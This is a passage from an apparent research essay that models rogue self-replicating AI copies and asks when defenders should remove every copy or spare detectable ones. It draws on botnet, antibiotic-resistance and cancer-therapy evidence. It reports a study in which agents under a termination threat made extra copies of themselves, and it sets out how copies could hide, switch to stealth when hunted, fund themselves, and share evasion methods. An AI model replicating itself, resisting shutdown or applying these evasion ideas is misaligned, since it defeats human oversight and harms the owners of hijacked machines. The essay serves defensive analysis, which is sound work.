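The least reliable assumption in all these conversions is that growth is proportional to work done. A copy that supports itself grows by spending what it has left after paying its bills, and the copy in the earlier example saved only $20 of the $100 it earned each day. If concealment cut its work and income by 15 per cent, as for Mistral-7B, it would save only $5 a day, and *c* would be 0.75 instead of 0.15. Even a 3 per cent loss would raise *c* to 0.15, enough to cross the lower threshold.

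In general, *c* is the share of income lost to hiding divided by the share the copy would otherwise save. Even a small loss can therefore make *c* large for a copy that barely breaks even. If a copy saved half its income, the 15 per cent loss would give a *c* of 0.30.

On hijacked machines the error is in the opposite direction, because the copy doesn't pay for the computing it uses. In the unassisted chain that Air and colleagues ran, each generation took about 54 minutes. Suppose the model's processing took a quarter of that time, and transfers and installation took the rest. If concealment slowed the processing as much as it slowed Qwen3-30B-A3B, each generation would take less than three minutes longer, so *c* would be about 0.05.

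Dispersal can even save money, because scattered hardware is often cheaper. Wu, Liu and colleagues compared hourly prices for eight GPUs. A large cloud company charged $13.88, and two platforms that rent out other people's machines charged $5.52 and $3.69. They estimated that a network of volunteers might cost only $0.35, based on what owners could earn from mining.

With ordinary software, the dispersed system in the *DeServe* tests ran at 42 per cent of the speed of the single-location system. If the dispersed system cost $5.52 an hour and the single-location one $13.88, the dispersed system would do about 5 per cent more work per dollar. At $3.69 an hour, it would do about 57 per cent more. A *c* of 0.58 in speed would then become a small advantage in money. The comparison is rough, because the cloud company's GPUs were a different model and the speeds were not measured on the machines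 that were priced.

Hosting prices can also determine whether a copy can reproduce at all. At $0.90 per million tokens, a copy that sold text would have to process 4,283 tokens a second to cover the cloud price, at least 1,139 on the rental platforms, and 108 at the mining rate. Counting both input and output, ordinary software across two sites processed about 75 tokens a second, too few to break even at any of those prices. The software built for delay processed about 870, which would be profitable only at the mining rate. For a copy using that software, finding hosts that cheap matters much more than the few per cent of speed it loses by spreading out.

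## Whether copies compete for the same machines and money

Even if evasion puts copies at a large disadvantage, defenders have a reason to spare detectable copies only if those copies take up something that evasive copies need. The model of detectable and evasive copies assumes that both variants use the same hosts. Real copies might share only some of their hosts, and the model's equations can show how much that matters.

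The earlier example has no takedown, an evasion cost of 0.2, and detectable copies filling 71 per cent of the hosts open to them. If evasive copies depend on exactly the same hosts, their number shrinks by 0.4 per cent a day. If detectable copies can reach only half of the hosts that evasive copies use, the number of evasive copies doubles every 44 days. With no overlap, it doubles every 20 days. To stop this growth, detectable copies would need access to about 90 per cent of the hosts that evasive copies use.

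Copies might rely on the same hijacked machines, rented GPUs, fraud victims or paid work. The best evidence is about hijacked machines, because malware has competed for them for years.

### Hijacked machines

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, broke into routers, cameras and other internet-connected devices and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. This pattern is consistent with a shortage of devices to infect, but the first plateau was not a fixed limit, because the total later reached 600,000.

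By then someone had published Mirai's source code, and other people were building their own strains. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked the contest between them in early 2018, using 7,500 decoy devices and a large block of unused internet addresses, and found 39 strains on about 204,000 devices. On an average day the strains infected 27,182 devices and lost 26,757, and 88.5 per cent of new infections were on devices that malware had exploited before. Griffioen calls the contest "largely a zero-sum game". The pool of vulnerable devices was saturated, so strains grew mostly at each other's expense.

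A device could usually hold only one strain, because Mirai shut down the services through which a rival could get in. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) notes that this would lock out even a manufacturer trying to install a protective program. Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting the device removed it and let other strains in again. *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (2020) describes many botnets racing to infect a device after a restart.

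Most devices carried only one strain throughout Griffioen's study: 175,000 did, while about 28,000 passed from one strain to another at least once. When the same strain reinfected a device, it took 1.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general. Griffioen suspects that operators noticed when devices dropped out and reinfected them immediately, but could not prove this.

Griffioen also estimated that each infection led to 1.0033 new ones. Any steady population has a figure close to one, so this doesn't show how fast a strain would spread without rivals. Griffioen's conference paper on the same contest, *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, concludes that the botnets would die out if their operators stopped seeding new infections. Some of the competition was therefore between operators rather than self-spreading programs. Removing one strain and seeing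 whether the others expanded would test competitive release directly, but nobody seems to have reported such a test.

Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average, a turnover of about 2 a day, which is a hundred times the 0.02 in the model's example. At saturation, an evasion cost of 0.2 would then halve the ratio of evasive to detectable copies in less than two days. Rogue AI copies would probably lose hosts more slowly, since they need larger machines and could store themselves on disk.

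Botnet operators may also have avoided competing. Hajime and Mozi, two botnets built on Mirai's code, had 10 and 15 ways of getting into devices, respectively, but shared only four. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) speculates that their operators kept the overlap low to have some devices to themselves. The number of shared methods doesn't show how many devices both could reach, because one method might work on most of them. But if rogue copies spread better on hosts that others can't use, the detectable copies meant to crowd out evasive ones might not be able to reach them.

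Malware that mines cryptocurrency competes more aggressively, because two miners on one server slow each other down. Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* describes samples that look for rival mining programs so that the newest miner gets the computing power. Security Affairs reports on a miner that deletes other miners and several known kinds of Linux malware, and Group-IB describes a mining botnet whose script shuts down competing programs. Fbot removed mining malware and then deleted itself. CoinDesk (2018) reported that it was unclear whether a rival or a well-meaning stranger had released it.

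These cases show that miners evict one another, but not how often. ITPro's *Cryptomining criminals are focusing on the cloud* describes two groups, 8220 and Kinsing, that often remove each other's malware from servers. Signals from Kinsing's malware fell from 2,000 in January 2021 to about 500 in August, by which time 8220 was the most active group. But 8220's signals also nearly halved between July and August. The counts don't show that the rivalry caused either decline.

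If copies can evict each other from hosts, that could undermine the case for sparing detectable copies. In the model, crowding only slows copying, so a copy keeps its host until turnover or takedown removes it. If a new arrival can instead evict the copy already there, a detectable copy can't hold a host against an evasive one. Rivals that look for busy programs would also remove active copies more often than quiet ones, which adds to the advantage of hiding. Trend Micro, quoted in PC Gamer's *Crypto-hackers have to play 'capture-the-flag in the cloud' to exploit victims' servers*, says the struggle for servers pushes mining groups to get better at removing competitors and resisting removal. Leaving rival copies in place might therefore lead to copies that defenders also find harder to remove.

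Routers are too small to run a large language model, but attackers also hijack more powerful machines. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign had exploited a two-year-old flaw in Ray, an open-source AI framework, to turn clusters of NVIDIA GPUs into a self-spreading cryptocurrency-mining botnet. Vulnerable clusters are presumably much scarcer than vulnerable routers, so a population of rogue copies might come close to occupying all of them.

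### Rented machines, victims and paid work

Rogue copies are less likely to exhaust the supply of rented GPUs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 copies each rent one GPU in a market of a million. If defenders removed 9,900 detectable copies, they would free about 1 per cent of the supply, so the remaining 100 copies would gain very little.

The part of the market open to rogue copies could be much smaller. Qu and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no legal identity and would struggle to use ordinary banking, so it would depend on providers that accept cryptocurrency or similar payments. Copies could compete for these providers' machines long before they affected GPU prices generally, although Qu and colleagues say the number of such providers is growing.

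Fraud is harder to assess, and no one seems to have measured how copies would compete for victims. A modest population of copies would not run out of potential victims. They might run out of people who still fell for a particular trick, but warnings would probably cause that before the copies had reached everyone susceptible.

Falling pay could limit how many copies can support themselves through paid work. Qu and colleagues expect agents that work continuously and copy themselves cheaply to push down pay for standardised digital tasks. Copies with the same skills could undercut one another until their income barely covered their running costs, the point at which hiding slows copying most.

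How much work rogue copies could win is uncertain. In tests from 2025 that Qu and colleagues cite, leading agents successfully completed only about 2.5 per cent of freelance-style projects. Current agents are much more capable, so their success rate is probably higher.

### Copies that pool their money

Copies that need the same resources might share them. Qu and colleagues describe several financial arrangements for an agent's offspring. Each copy could keep its own earnings, all the copies could share one wallet, or each could keep a private wallet and pass some of its surplus to a wallet shared with the developer.

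If detectable and evasive copies shared a wallet, the evasive ones could lose the disadvantage that adaptive therapy would exploit. In the earlier example, a detectable copy saved $20 a day towards its next machine and an evasive one saved $15. If equal numbers of each pooled their savings and divided new machines evenly, each copy would have $17.50 a day to spend on copying. Both variants would then copy at the same rate, while takedown still removed more of the detectable ones. If hiding cost $20 a day, an evasive copy could not reproduce on its own, but it would have $10 a day from the pool, so sparing detectable copies would help evasive ones spread.

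Identical weights do not guarantee this kind of cooperation, because copies could have different instructions or owners. Mirai's descendants shared much of their code but competed for devices for different people. Copies with the same owner can compete too. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) found that many successful criminal operations mined through several pools at once. Mining pools combine the work of many miners and divide the reward, so an operation's miners in different pools were competing with one another. Using several pools also made the operation harder to shut down.

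Qu and colleagues note that a developer who controls a common wallet could stop the copies from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the money. They expect shared arrangements to appear before fully independent ones, because developers can profit from them.

### Effects through the defenders

Even copies that share no machines or money can affect one another, because they face the same defenders. Ecologists call a similar effect apparent competition, in which two prey species harm each other by supporting a common predator.

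Detectable copies can harm evasive ones by provoking defences that work against both. Griffioen says that publicity about botnets like Mirai led owners to secure their devices, which left fewer for any strain to infect. Lawmakers reacted more slowly. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a device security bill that US senators introduced in August 2017 stalled but laid the groundwork for a law passed in 2020. Nearly a decade after Mirai's code became public, attackers still widely exploit devices with default passwords.

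A measure that applies to everyone can strongly affect copies that hide, as changes to the cryptocurrency Monero show. Its developers periodically altered the mining calculation to discourage specialised hardware, which forced all miners to update their software. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that only 3.5 per cent of 2,235 criminal mining operations were still active after the third of three changes in 2018 and 2019, compared with 13 per cent of the 15 that had earned the most. Some operations may have stopped for other reasons or been slow to update, but the comparison suggests that better-funded ones were more likely to survive.

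Detectable copies can also shelter evasive ones by taking up defenders' time. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported criminal accounts to mining pools, one of the most cooperative pools would block only accounts with many connected machines, so operations that looked smaller could carry on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators have 100 hours a day and need one hour to remove a detectable copy and ten to remove an evasive one. If they remove 90 detectable copies a day, they have time for only one evasive copy. Once the detectable copies are gone, they can remove ten evasive copies a day. In the model's example of strong takedown, defenders had to find evasive copies about seven times as fast to eliminate them, so this tenfold increase could outweigh the effect of competitive release.

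The effect of detectable copies on evasive ones therefore depends partly on how defenders respond. An outbreak of detectable copies hurts evasive ones if it leads defenders to fix a weakness that both exploit, but helps them if it distracts defenders who remove copies one at a time.

### Crowding by human-directed AI

Human-directed AI already uses most of the computing power and serves most of the customers that self-supporting rogue copies would need. Boudry similarly says in a footnote that feral AI systems would have to compete with benign, domesticated ones. If lawful systems account for most of the competition, leaving rogue copies running adds almost nothing to it.

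Everyone who mines the cryptocurrency Monero competes for the same rewards, because the network issues new coins at a set rate. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil estimate that criminal operations had mined about 4.4 per cent of the coins in circulation. If that share roughly matches their computing power, removing every criminal operation except one small one would have raised the remaining one's income by less than 5 per cent, because nearly all its competition came from miners outside these operations, most of them presumably lawful.

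The same argument probably applies to rented GPUs and paid work. If human-directed systems take most of the resources that detectable copies lose when defenders remove them, evasive copies gain little. Takedown is then less risky, and the case for sparing detectable copies is weaker.

The argument works less well for hijacked machines. Lawful AI does not usually run on other people's routers, and its growth may give rogue copies more places to run. For example, the clusters in the ShadowRay campaign were vulnerable because their owners had installed software for AI work. Rogue copies may face some competition from other malware, since criminal cryptocurrency miners want the same GPUs and already remove rivals.

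Sparing detectable copies therefore makes most sense if rogue copies depend on hijacked machines and occupy most of them. But defenders who find a detectable copy on such a machine could often remove it and fix the flaw that let it in. The fix would also keep out any evasive copy that relied on the same flaw, even after a restart.

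## Whether the cost lasts when copies can change themselves

Defenders can exploit even a large evasion cost only while it lasts. A lineage might find a way to hide that slows it less, hide only while defenders are hunting it, or take a better method from another lineage. New releases could also sustain an evasive variant, however badly it did on its own. Much of the evidence comes from bacteria, because doctors have often cut back on an antibiotic and then checked whether resistance declined.

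### Repairs that restore growth

Most kinds of antibiotic resistance have a fitness cost. Andersson and Hughes (2010), in *Antibiotic resistance and its cost*, inferred that sensitive bacteria should therefore outcompete resistant ones when doctors use less of a drug, but concluded from the available data that this would happen slowly.

One possible reason is compensation, where further mutations restore a resistant bacterium's growth without removing its resistance. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* (MacLean and Vogwill, 2014) describes a classic experiment in which Schrag and Perrot let streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* evolve without streptomycin. They expected the resistance to disappear, but it persisted because the bacteria acquired mutations that restored their growth. Later experiments, covering at least eight classes of antibiotic, almost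 always had the same result.

Resistance can also persist outside the laboratory. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, Livermore and colleagues, 2001) compared samples collected at the Royal London Hospital in 1991 and 1999. Over those years, British doctors cut sulphonamide prescriptions from 320,000 a year to 7,000. The share of samples that were resistant was 39.7 per cent in 1991 and 46.0 per cent in 1999, a rise that could be due to chance.

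Compensation may have had little to do with the persistence of sulphonamide resistance. Enne and colleagues attribute it mainly to genetic linkage. The resistance genes often sat beside genes for resistance to other drugs, so a bacterium that survived one of those drugs kept its sulphonamide resistance too. Evasion could persist in rogue copies for the same reason. If a single adapter both hid a copy and made it better at paid work, the adapter could keep spreading after takedowns had stopped.

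Studies of patients are more encouraging for defenders. MacLean and Vogwill found 13 studies that compared resistant and sensitive bacteria from the same setting, and in 12 of them the resistant bacteria competed less well when the drug was absent. In children who had taken amoxicillin, resistance among *Haemophilus* bacteria returned to its usual level within 12 weeks.

*Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) collects larger examples. After Vietnam replaced the malaria drug piperaquine as its first choice, the share of resistant parasites fell from over 80 per cent to nearly zero in a year and a half. When Denmark banned a drug from farms, about 75 per cent of one kind of gut bacterium in chickens resisted a related class of antibiotics. Within a few years, less than 5 per cent did. But when doctors in one Swedish county cut their use of the antibiotic trimethoprim by about 85 per cent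 for two years, resistance hardly changed. Pennings deliberately concentrates on successes and warns that researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

MacLean and Vogwill think that laboratory experiments overstate compensation because they begin with a single resistant clone, which can recover its lost fitness without competition from sensitive bacteria. In a patient, some sensitive bacteria usually survive treatment and may replace the resistant ones before that happens. Resistance mutations reduce fitness by about 20 per cent on average, and the formula MacLean and Vogwill use implies that sensitive bacteria would then grow from 1 per cent of the survivors to half in about 21 generations. They note that the formula leaves out compensation and variation in drug levels within the body.

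The same race would take much longer in the model of detectable and evasive copies. With an evasion cost of 0.2, no takedown and plenty of room, detectable copies would need about 330 days to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, and evasive copies would have that time to find a repair.

Software engineers can make comparable repairs quickly. In two of the systems described earlier, better software reduced the slowdown from encryption or dispersal, lowering *c* from 0.58 to 0.03 or less. Those engineers had machines to test on and knew what was slowing their programs down. A rogue copy would need similar knowledge, but a capable coding agent might well acquire it in much less than 330 days.

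One successful repair would still spread slowly by selection alone. Suppose one evasive copy in 1,000 cuts its *c* from 0.2 to 0.1. Even with unlimited room to grow, its descendants would need about 1,000 days to make up half of the evasive population. The threat is therefore much greater if many copies can repair themselves independently or pass the repair to one another.

Repairs can also be incomplete. MacLean and Vogwill describe *Salmonella* whose compensating mutations restored growth better in laboratory cultures than in mice. Dunai, Spohn and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* that *E. coli* with several resistance mutations often became less resistant within 480 generations without the drug. A rogue copy might similarly recover its speed on one kind of host but not another, or become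 easier to find as it sped up.

### Hiding only when hunted

Some bacteria avoid most of the cost of resistance by turning it on only when they encounter the drug. *Competition between VanUG Repressor and VanRG Activator Leads to Rheostatic Control* measured this cost in *Enterococcus faecalis*, a gut bacterium with a type of vancomycin resistance. It found no sign of a cost while the resistance was off. When vancomycin turned it on, the bacteria grew 7 per cent more slowly. A strain without one of the genes that regulate the response grew 26 per cent more slowly. *Environmental and genetic modulation of the phenotypic expression of antibiotic resistance* suggests that such switches probably evolved because expressing resistance is costly.

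With a switch of this kind, evasive copies could stop hiding during a pause in takedown and multiply as fast as detectable copies, so the pause would not lower the ratio of evasive to detectable copies. They would still have to hide, and grow more slowly, whenever takedown resumed.

*Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) works out when an attacker should switch from fast spread to stealth. Its model has two variants of one piece of malware. The aggressive variant infects every vulnerable machine it meets, and the traffic makes it visible to defenders. The passive variant damages the machine it is on but never spreads, so defenders can't see it. The attacker controls a small, fixed group of machines and uses them to plant one variant or the other on each new machine.

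If *Z* is the share of machines with the aggressive variant and *P* the share with the passive one, the attacker tries to maximise the total over time of

*f*(*Z* + *P*) − *g*(*Z*)

Here *f* is the damage from all infected machines, and *g* is the penalty for being visible, which depends only on the aggressive variant. Each further infection adds no more damage than the one before. In the basic model, each further visible infection adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before.

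Eshghi and colleagues proved that an attacker who can plant any mixture of the two variants at any time does best by planting only the aggressive variant up to a certain time and only the passive one afterwards. The result also holds when the attacker can convert aggressive infections into passive ones, and when defenders respond to visible infections by restricting contact between machines. In simulations, the best time to switch came earlier when the aggressive variant spread faster by itself.

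This plan depends on one attacker being in charge. The passive variant leaves no offspring, so its *c* is 1, and its numbers grow only because the attacker keeps planting it. An attacker can accept that in return for more damage overall. If separate lineages were competing, one that stopped copying would be outnumbered by those that kept copying. The attacker also has a fixed deadline, and as it approaches, further spread has less time to add to the damage.

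Selection could still favour a milder version of the same schedule. In the model's example of light takedown, with an evasion cost of 0.2, hiding reduces a copy's growth while hosts are mostly empty and increases it once copies fill more than 35 per cent of capacity. Copies that inherited a rule to start hiding at that point would do better over time than copies that always hid or never hid. To follow the rule, a copy would need some sign of crowding, such as how long it took to find a free host.

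A copy can't react once defenders have removed it, so hiding in response to takedown depends on the survivors noticing that others are disappearing. If they took five days to notice under the strong takedown in the example, defenders would by then have removed about 22 per cent of the copies. Copies that checked on one another more often would react sooner, but the extra traffic could make them easier to find.

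### Agents threatened with termination

Tests provide some evidence that threats can change how much AI agents copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents two jobs on a cluster of machines without telling them to replicate. One job was to keep a busy service responsive. The other was to keep the agent's service available while an automated process shut instances down to save resources. The researchers ran ten trials per model for each job and recorded how often each agent made more copies than the job required. The table shows eight of the 13 model configurations in their main results.

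| Model | Excess copies, busy service | Excess copies, termination threat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the models that made excess copies more often under threat, but only five of the 13 configurations did. Seven made them less often under threat, and one never made them in either job. The two jobs also differed in ways other than the threat. Agents facing termination had instructions to keep their service running, so making extra copies may have been an overzealous attempt to obey.

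For a cleaner comparison, the researchers repeated the first job with four models but forbade the agents to use cluster resources. They then added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the warning, o4-mini made excess copies in two of ten trials, up from none in ten without it. The number did not change for the other three models. Two extra trials are weak evidence that a threat of shutdown makes agents copy themselves more.

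The copies were also less independent than a rogue copy would be. The agents built on Claude and OpenAI models duplicated a service that still relied on a model running elsewhere.

All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has since added a scenario with persistent termination threats to a risk assessment of 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

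Responding to a threat is not evolution, because it involves no inheritance or selection. The agents that responded in these tests also did so by making more copies, which would probably make a rogue population easier to notice. The tests show that some agents adjust their copying to circumstances, which is part of what switching requires, but they do not show whether agents would hide when hunted and stop hiding afterwards.

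### Borrowing a cheaper method

Bacteria can also acquire resistance from one another, often on plasmids, pieces of DNA that can pass between cells. Enne and colleagues found one of the two sulphonamide resistance genes they studied on large plasmids, at least some of which could transfer themselves and carried resistance to several drugs. MacLean and Vogwill report that resistance acquired on such mobile DNA reduces fitness less, on average, than resistance from mutations in the bacterium's chromosome. According to the review *Beyond the Resistome*, some plasmids carry resistance together with genes that offset the resulting loss of fitness, so a bacterium can acquire both at once.

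If rogue copies could exchange code or instructions, a repair would no longer have to spread by descent. Suppose, as before, that one copy cuts its *c* from 0.2 to 0.1. If it could send the improvement to every other evasive copy, the whole variant would have a *c* of 0.1 within days instead of years. That is below the lower threshold of 0.13 under light takedown, so evasive copies would gain share whether or not the hosts were full.

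If detectable copies also borrowed the evasion method, defenders would lose the competitors they had spared, even if they took none of them down. Repair and switching reduce the evasive copies' handicap but don't change the detectable copies.

Borrowing might not work so smoothly. MacLean and Vogwill cite a study of *Pseudomonas* in which the cost of resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin depended mainly on which strain carried it. Likewise, a way of hiding that hardly slowed a copy on a rented GPU could greatly slow one on a television box. Copies with different owners might not share what they had learned, and accepting code from an unknown source would be risky. Widespread borrowing would also make the copies more alike, so defenders who learned to recognise the shared method could find every copy that used it.

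### New releases

An evasive variant with a lasting handicap can also persist if new copies keep arriving. Cadotte describes this with a source and sink model, in which one population keeps supplying another that would die out by itself:

*U*(*t* + 1) = *bU*(*t*) + *F*

*U*(*t*) is the number of unauthorised copies in generation *t*, *b* is the average number of successors each copy leaves, and *F* is the number of new arrivals per generation. If *b* is below 1, every lineage is expected to shrink.

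If *b* = 0.5 and *F* = 10, a population that starts from nothing is 10 after one generation, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and it settles at 20. At that size, each generation has ten successors of existing copies and ten new copies. If the releases stopped, the population would halve every generation. In general, the population settles at *F*/(1 − *b*).

The burden of hiding still affects how many copies there are. If the same copies would each leave 0.9 successors without it, releasing ten per generation would sustain 100 of them. The burden therefore reduces the population by four-fifths but can't eliminate it while releases continue. Cadotte also shows that if the source grows, the unauthorised population eventually grows at the same rate, even though each unauthorised lineage is dying out.

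New evasive copies could come from people who keep releasing modified models or from developers who repeatedly lose control of their systems. Mirai's descendants seem to have depended on such a supply, since Griffioen concluded that they would die out if their operators stopped launching new infections. Pennings similarly explains some failures to reverse drug resistance by resistant microbes arriving from neighbouring regions faster than selection removes them.

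Detectable copies could also produce evasive ones. Suppose defenders spared 1,000 detectable copies, each left one successor per generation, and 1 per cent of those successors were evasive. That would add ten evasive copies per generation and sustain an evasive population of 20. The benefit of sparing detectable copies as competitors would then have to outweigh the harm from the evasive copies they produced.

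### Costs that redesign can't remove

The argument for a lasting evasion cost is strongest for copies that hide by doing less. Better software might double the output of a hidden copy running at half speed, but it would do the same for a detectable copy, so the hidden copy would still produce half as much. Only an improvement that helps hidden copies more than detectable ones reduces *c*.

Malware designers have faced a similar tradeoff. Eshghi and colleagues mention Stuxnet, which targeted centrifuge control software. Its designers worried that it was not spreading enough and released a second version that spread faster, at greater risk of exposure. Defenders discovered Stuxnet after it had spread beyond its target. Regin, which was more selective, operated for at least six years before anyone found it.

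Distance is another limit. Software can handle other requests during the delay between distant machines, but it can't shorten the delay for a copy working through one long task.

Adapting to takedown might even increase evasive copies' handicap when takedown stops. Blechman and Wright (2024), in *Vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (VRSA) can overcome the cost of antibiotic resistance*, grew resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in vancomycin, and the bacteria evolved to do better with the drug but worse without it. Rogue copies that adapted to constant takedown in the same way would fall further behind detectable copies during a pause, unless they could also switch their adaptations off.

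A copy can still escape the disadvantage of idleness if it can disguise its work well enough that it doesn't need to do less of it. The disadvantage is therefore most likely to last where defenders can detect unexplained activity, for example from processor use or electricity bills, however the copy disguises it.

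## What follows for takedown

Defenders facing a rogue population could remove every copy they find, or they could limit takedowns so that detectable copies survive to compete with evasive ones. With either policy, they could also increase the resources that hiding takes and reduce the number of available hosts.

### Removing every copy defenders can find

Maximal takedown selects strongly for evasion, but only once an evasive variant exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new copy in 10,000 is evasive. If defenders wipe out a population after it has made 100 copies, there is a 1 per cent chance that any of them was evasive. After 10,000 copies the chance is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. Early removal can therefore end an outbreak before an evasive copy appears.

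Goldie and Coldman made the same argument for treating tumours early, but the evidence from patients is mixed. Strobl and colleagues report that early studies of breast cancer linked a longer wait between surgery and chemotherapy with faster progression, but that the evidence weakened as larger studies followed. The argument may apply better to rogue AI, because a tumour usually contains hundreds of millions of cells by the time doctors find it, whereas defenders might catch an outbreak at a few dozen copies.

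Defenders could also combine detection methods, as doctors combined four drugs to get the first lasting remissions in childhood leukaemia. If each of two unrelated methods misses one copy in 10,000, only one in 100 million escapes both. This calculation fails if a single change lets a copy escape both methods, as becoming less active might.

Investigators shouldn't ease off once few copies remain in sight, because in the model evasive copies multiply for months while the total falls. Norton and Simon argued in 1977 that doctors should treat the last remnants of a solid tumour most intensively. In a later trial that Strobl and colleagues describe, women who had chemotherapy every two weeks after breast surgery, instead of every three, had a 26 per cent lower annual risk of recurrence. The parallel is loose, since Norton and Simon worried that drugs would miss cells that weren't dividing, but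 the practical advice still applies. Once investigators have cleared the detectable copies, they should spend the freed time finding the evasive ones.

### When sparing detectable copies would pay

Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, worked out when containing an infection is better than trying to eliminate it. They assume that a patient stays well until the number of microbes exceeds an acceptable burden, at which point treatment fails. Aggressive treatment removes all the drug-sensitive microbes as fast as possible, while containment removes just enough of them to keep the total at that level.

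Sensitive microbes affect resistant ones in two opposite ways. They hold them back by competing with them, and they add to them by mutating. The effects cancel out when the number of resistant microbes equals

*R*balance = *ε*(1 − *δP*max) / [*δ*(1 − *c*I)(1 + *c*C)]

Here *P*max is the acceptable burden, *ε* is the fraction of sensitive offspring that become resistant, and *δ* is the strength of competition. Resistance can slow a microbe's growth by the fraction *c*I and increase its vulnerability to crowding by the fraction *c*C.

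Containment works better if the resistant population is already above this balance threshold when containment begins. Aggressive treatment works better if even the acceptable burden is below the threshold. Between those cases, either can work better, because containment first speeds up the resistant population's growth and later slows it.

The formula also applies to the model of detectable and evasive copies, where *δ* is 1/*K* and *c*I is the evasion cost, *c*. Suppose there is room for 10,000 copies, defenders will tolerate 5,000, *c* is 0.2, and 1 per cent of detectable copies' offspring are evasive. Sparing detectable copies holds back evasive ones only if there are already more than about 63 evasive copies. If defenders would tolerate no more than about 120 copies, sparing detectable ones never helps.

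If evasion had no cost, the threshold would fall from 63 to 50. A growth cost therefore narrows the case for containment, because competitors have less growth to suppress. This contradicts what Hansen and colleagues call conventional wisdom. Extra vulnerability to crowding widens the case. During a pause, the growth cost still matters because it makes evasive copies decline in a full population.

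An experiment with *E. coli* supports the basic idea. *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* describes bioreactors in which a computer adjusted the antibiotic to hold bacteria at a set density. Resistant bacteria took significantly longer to exceed that density when the vessel also held as many sensitive bacteria as the density allowed. The delay appeared only when the set density was high enough.

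That is awkward for anyone hoping to use the method on rogue copies, because defenders would gain most by tolerating an outbreak nearly as large as the one they feared. Hansen and colleagues calculate that containment can last more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment if the acceptable burden is 80 per cent of the level at which resistant microbes would stop growing on their own, and more than 1.5 times as long if it is 60 per cent.

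### Counting copies that hide

Restrained takedown works only when hosts are nearly full, and it can shrink the evasive population only if evasion also puts copies at a lasting disadvantage. Defenders have to count both evasive and detectable copies to know whether it is working. Doctors struggle to make the equivalent measurement in cancer. Prostate-specific antigen tracks the size of a tumour but doesn't show how much of it is resistant, and Hansen and colleagues note that resistant cells are often undetectable when doctors have to choose a treatment.

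Blood tests for tumour DNA may help, since they can reveal both the amount of cancer and its make-up. Wu and colleagues cite a colorectal cancer trial in which such tests helped identify patients whose resistant cells had disappeared during a break from a drug, so that doctors could use it again successfully. Two melanoma trials are now using the tests to guide adaptive therapy. Wu and colleagues advise doctors to reconsider the strategy if resistant cells expand despite it, and defenders against a rogue AI would likewise need to count evasive copies to know when to stop.

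As an invented example, suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 detectable copies and 1,000 evasive ones, and a survey finds half of the detectable copies and 5 per cent of the evasive ones. Defenders would see 500 detectable and 50 evasive copies, and might conclude that 9 per cent of the population was evasive when the true share was half.

Ecologists correct for animals they miss by surveying twice and counting how many appear in both surveys. If defenders ran two independent surveys and pooled the variants, about 252 copies would appear in both, and the standard formula would give a population of about 1,200 instead of 2,000. Treating the variants separately would remove this bias, but only two or three evasive copies would appear in both surveys. The estimate would be 2,500 evasive copies if one appeared in both and 500 if five did.

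Decoy machines, like those Griffioen used to study Mirai's descendants, would avoid part of the problem, because defenders can inspect everything on a machine they own. Defenders could use the rate at which evasive copies arrived to tell whether their number was rising, provided the copies didn't recognise decoys and stay away.

Monitoring from outside is much less developed. Bollinger and colleagues rated 12 kinds of trace that an AI system beyond human control might leave. They considered replication across infrastructure highly informative, but rated the feasibility of monitoring it as low, or high if investigators had a regulator's access to companies' records. They concluded that public information alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Adaptive therapy depends on timely measurements, so a policy modelled on it would currently be guesswork.

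### Objections to sparing rogue copies

Copies that defenders spare go on doing harm. Hansen and colleagues accept that for some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, no burden is acceptable, and the same might be true of copies that commit fraud or attack hospitals. Even in the model's favourable case, defenders would have to leave 71 per cent of host capacity occupied for 173 days to halve the number of evasive copies. A cancer patient who carries a larger tumour stands to benefit and can agree to the risk, whereas the owners of hijacked machines would not have agreed to it.

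Spared copies may also become evasive by rewriting themselves. If half their offspring were evasive as a result, the balance threshold in the earlier example would rise from 63 copies to 3,125. Sparing detectable copies would then help only when evasive ones already made up more than 60 per cent of the 5,000 copies that defenders were willing to tolerate.

Unlike a tumour cell under treatment, an AI system might work out the strategy being used against it. Copies that noticed which of their relatives survived could imitate them, even without understanding why they survived, while concealing more harmful activity. If defenders used an inherited trait to decide which copies to spare, that trait would spread and become a less reliable sign that a copy was detectable.

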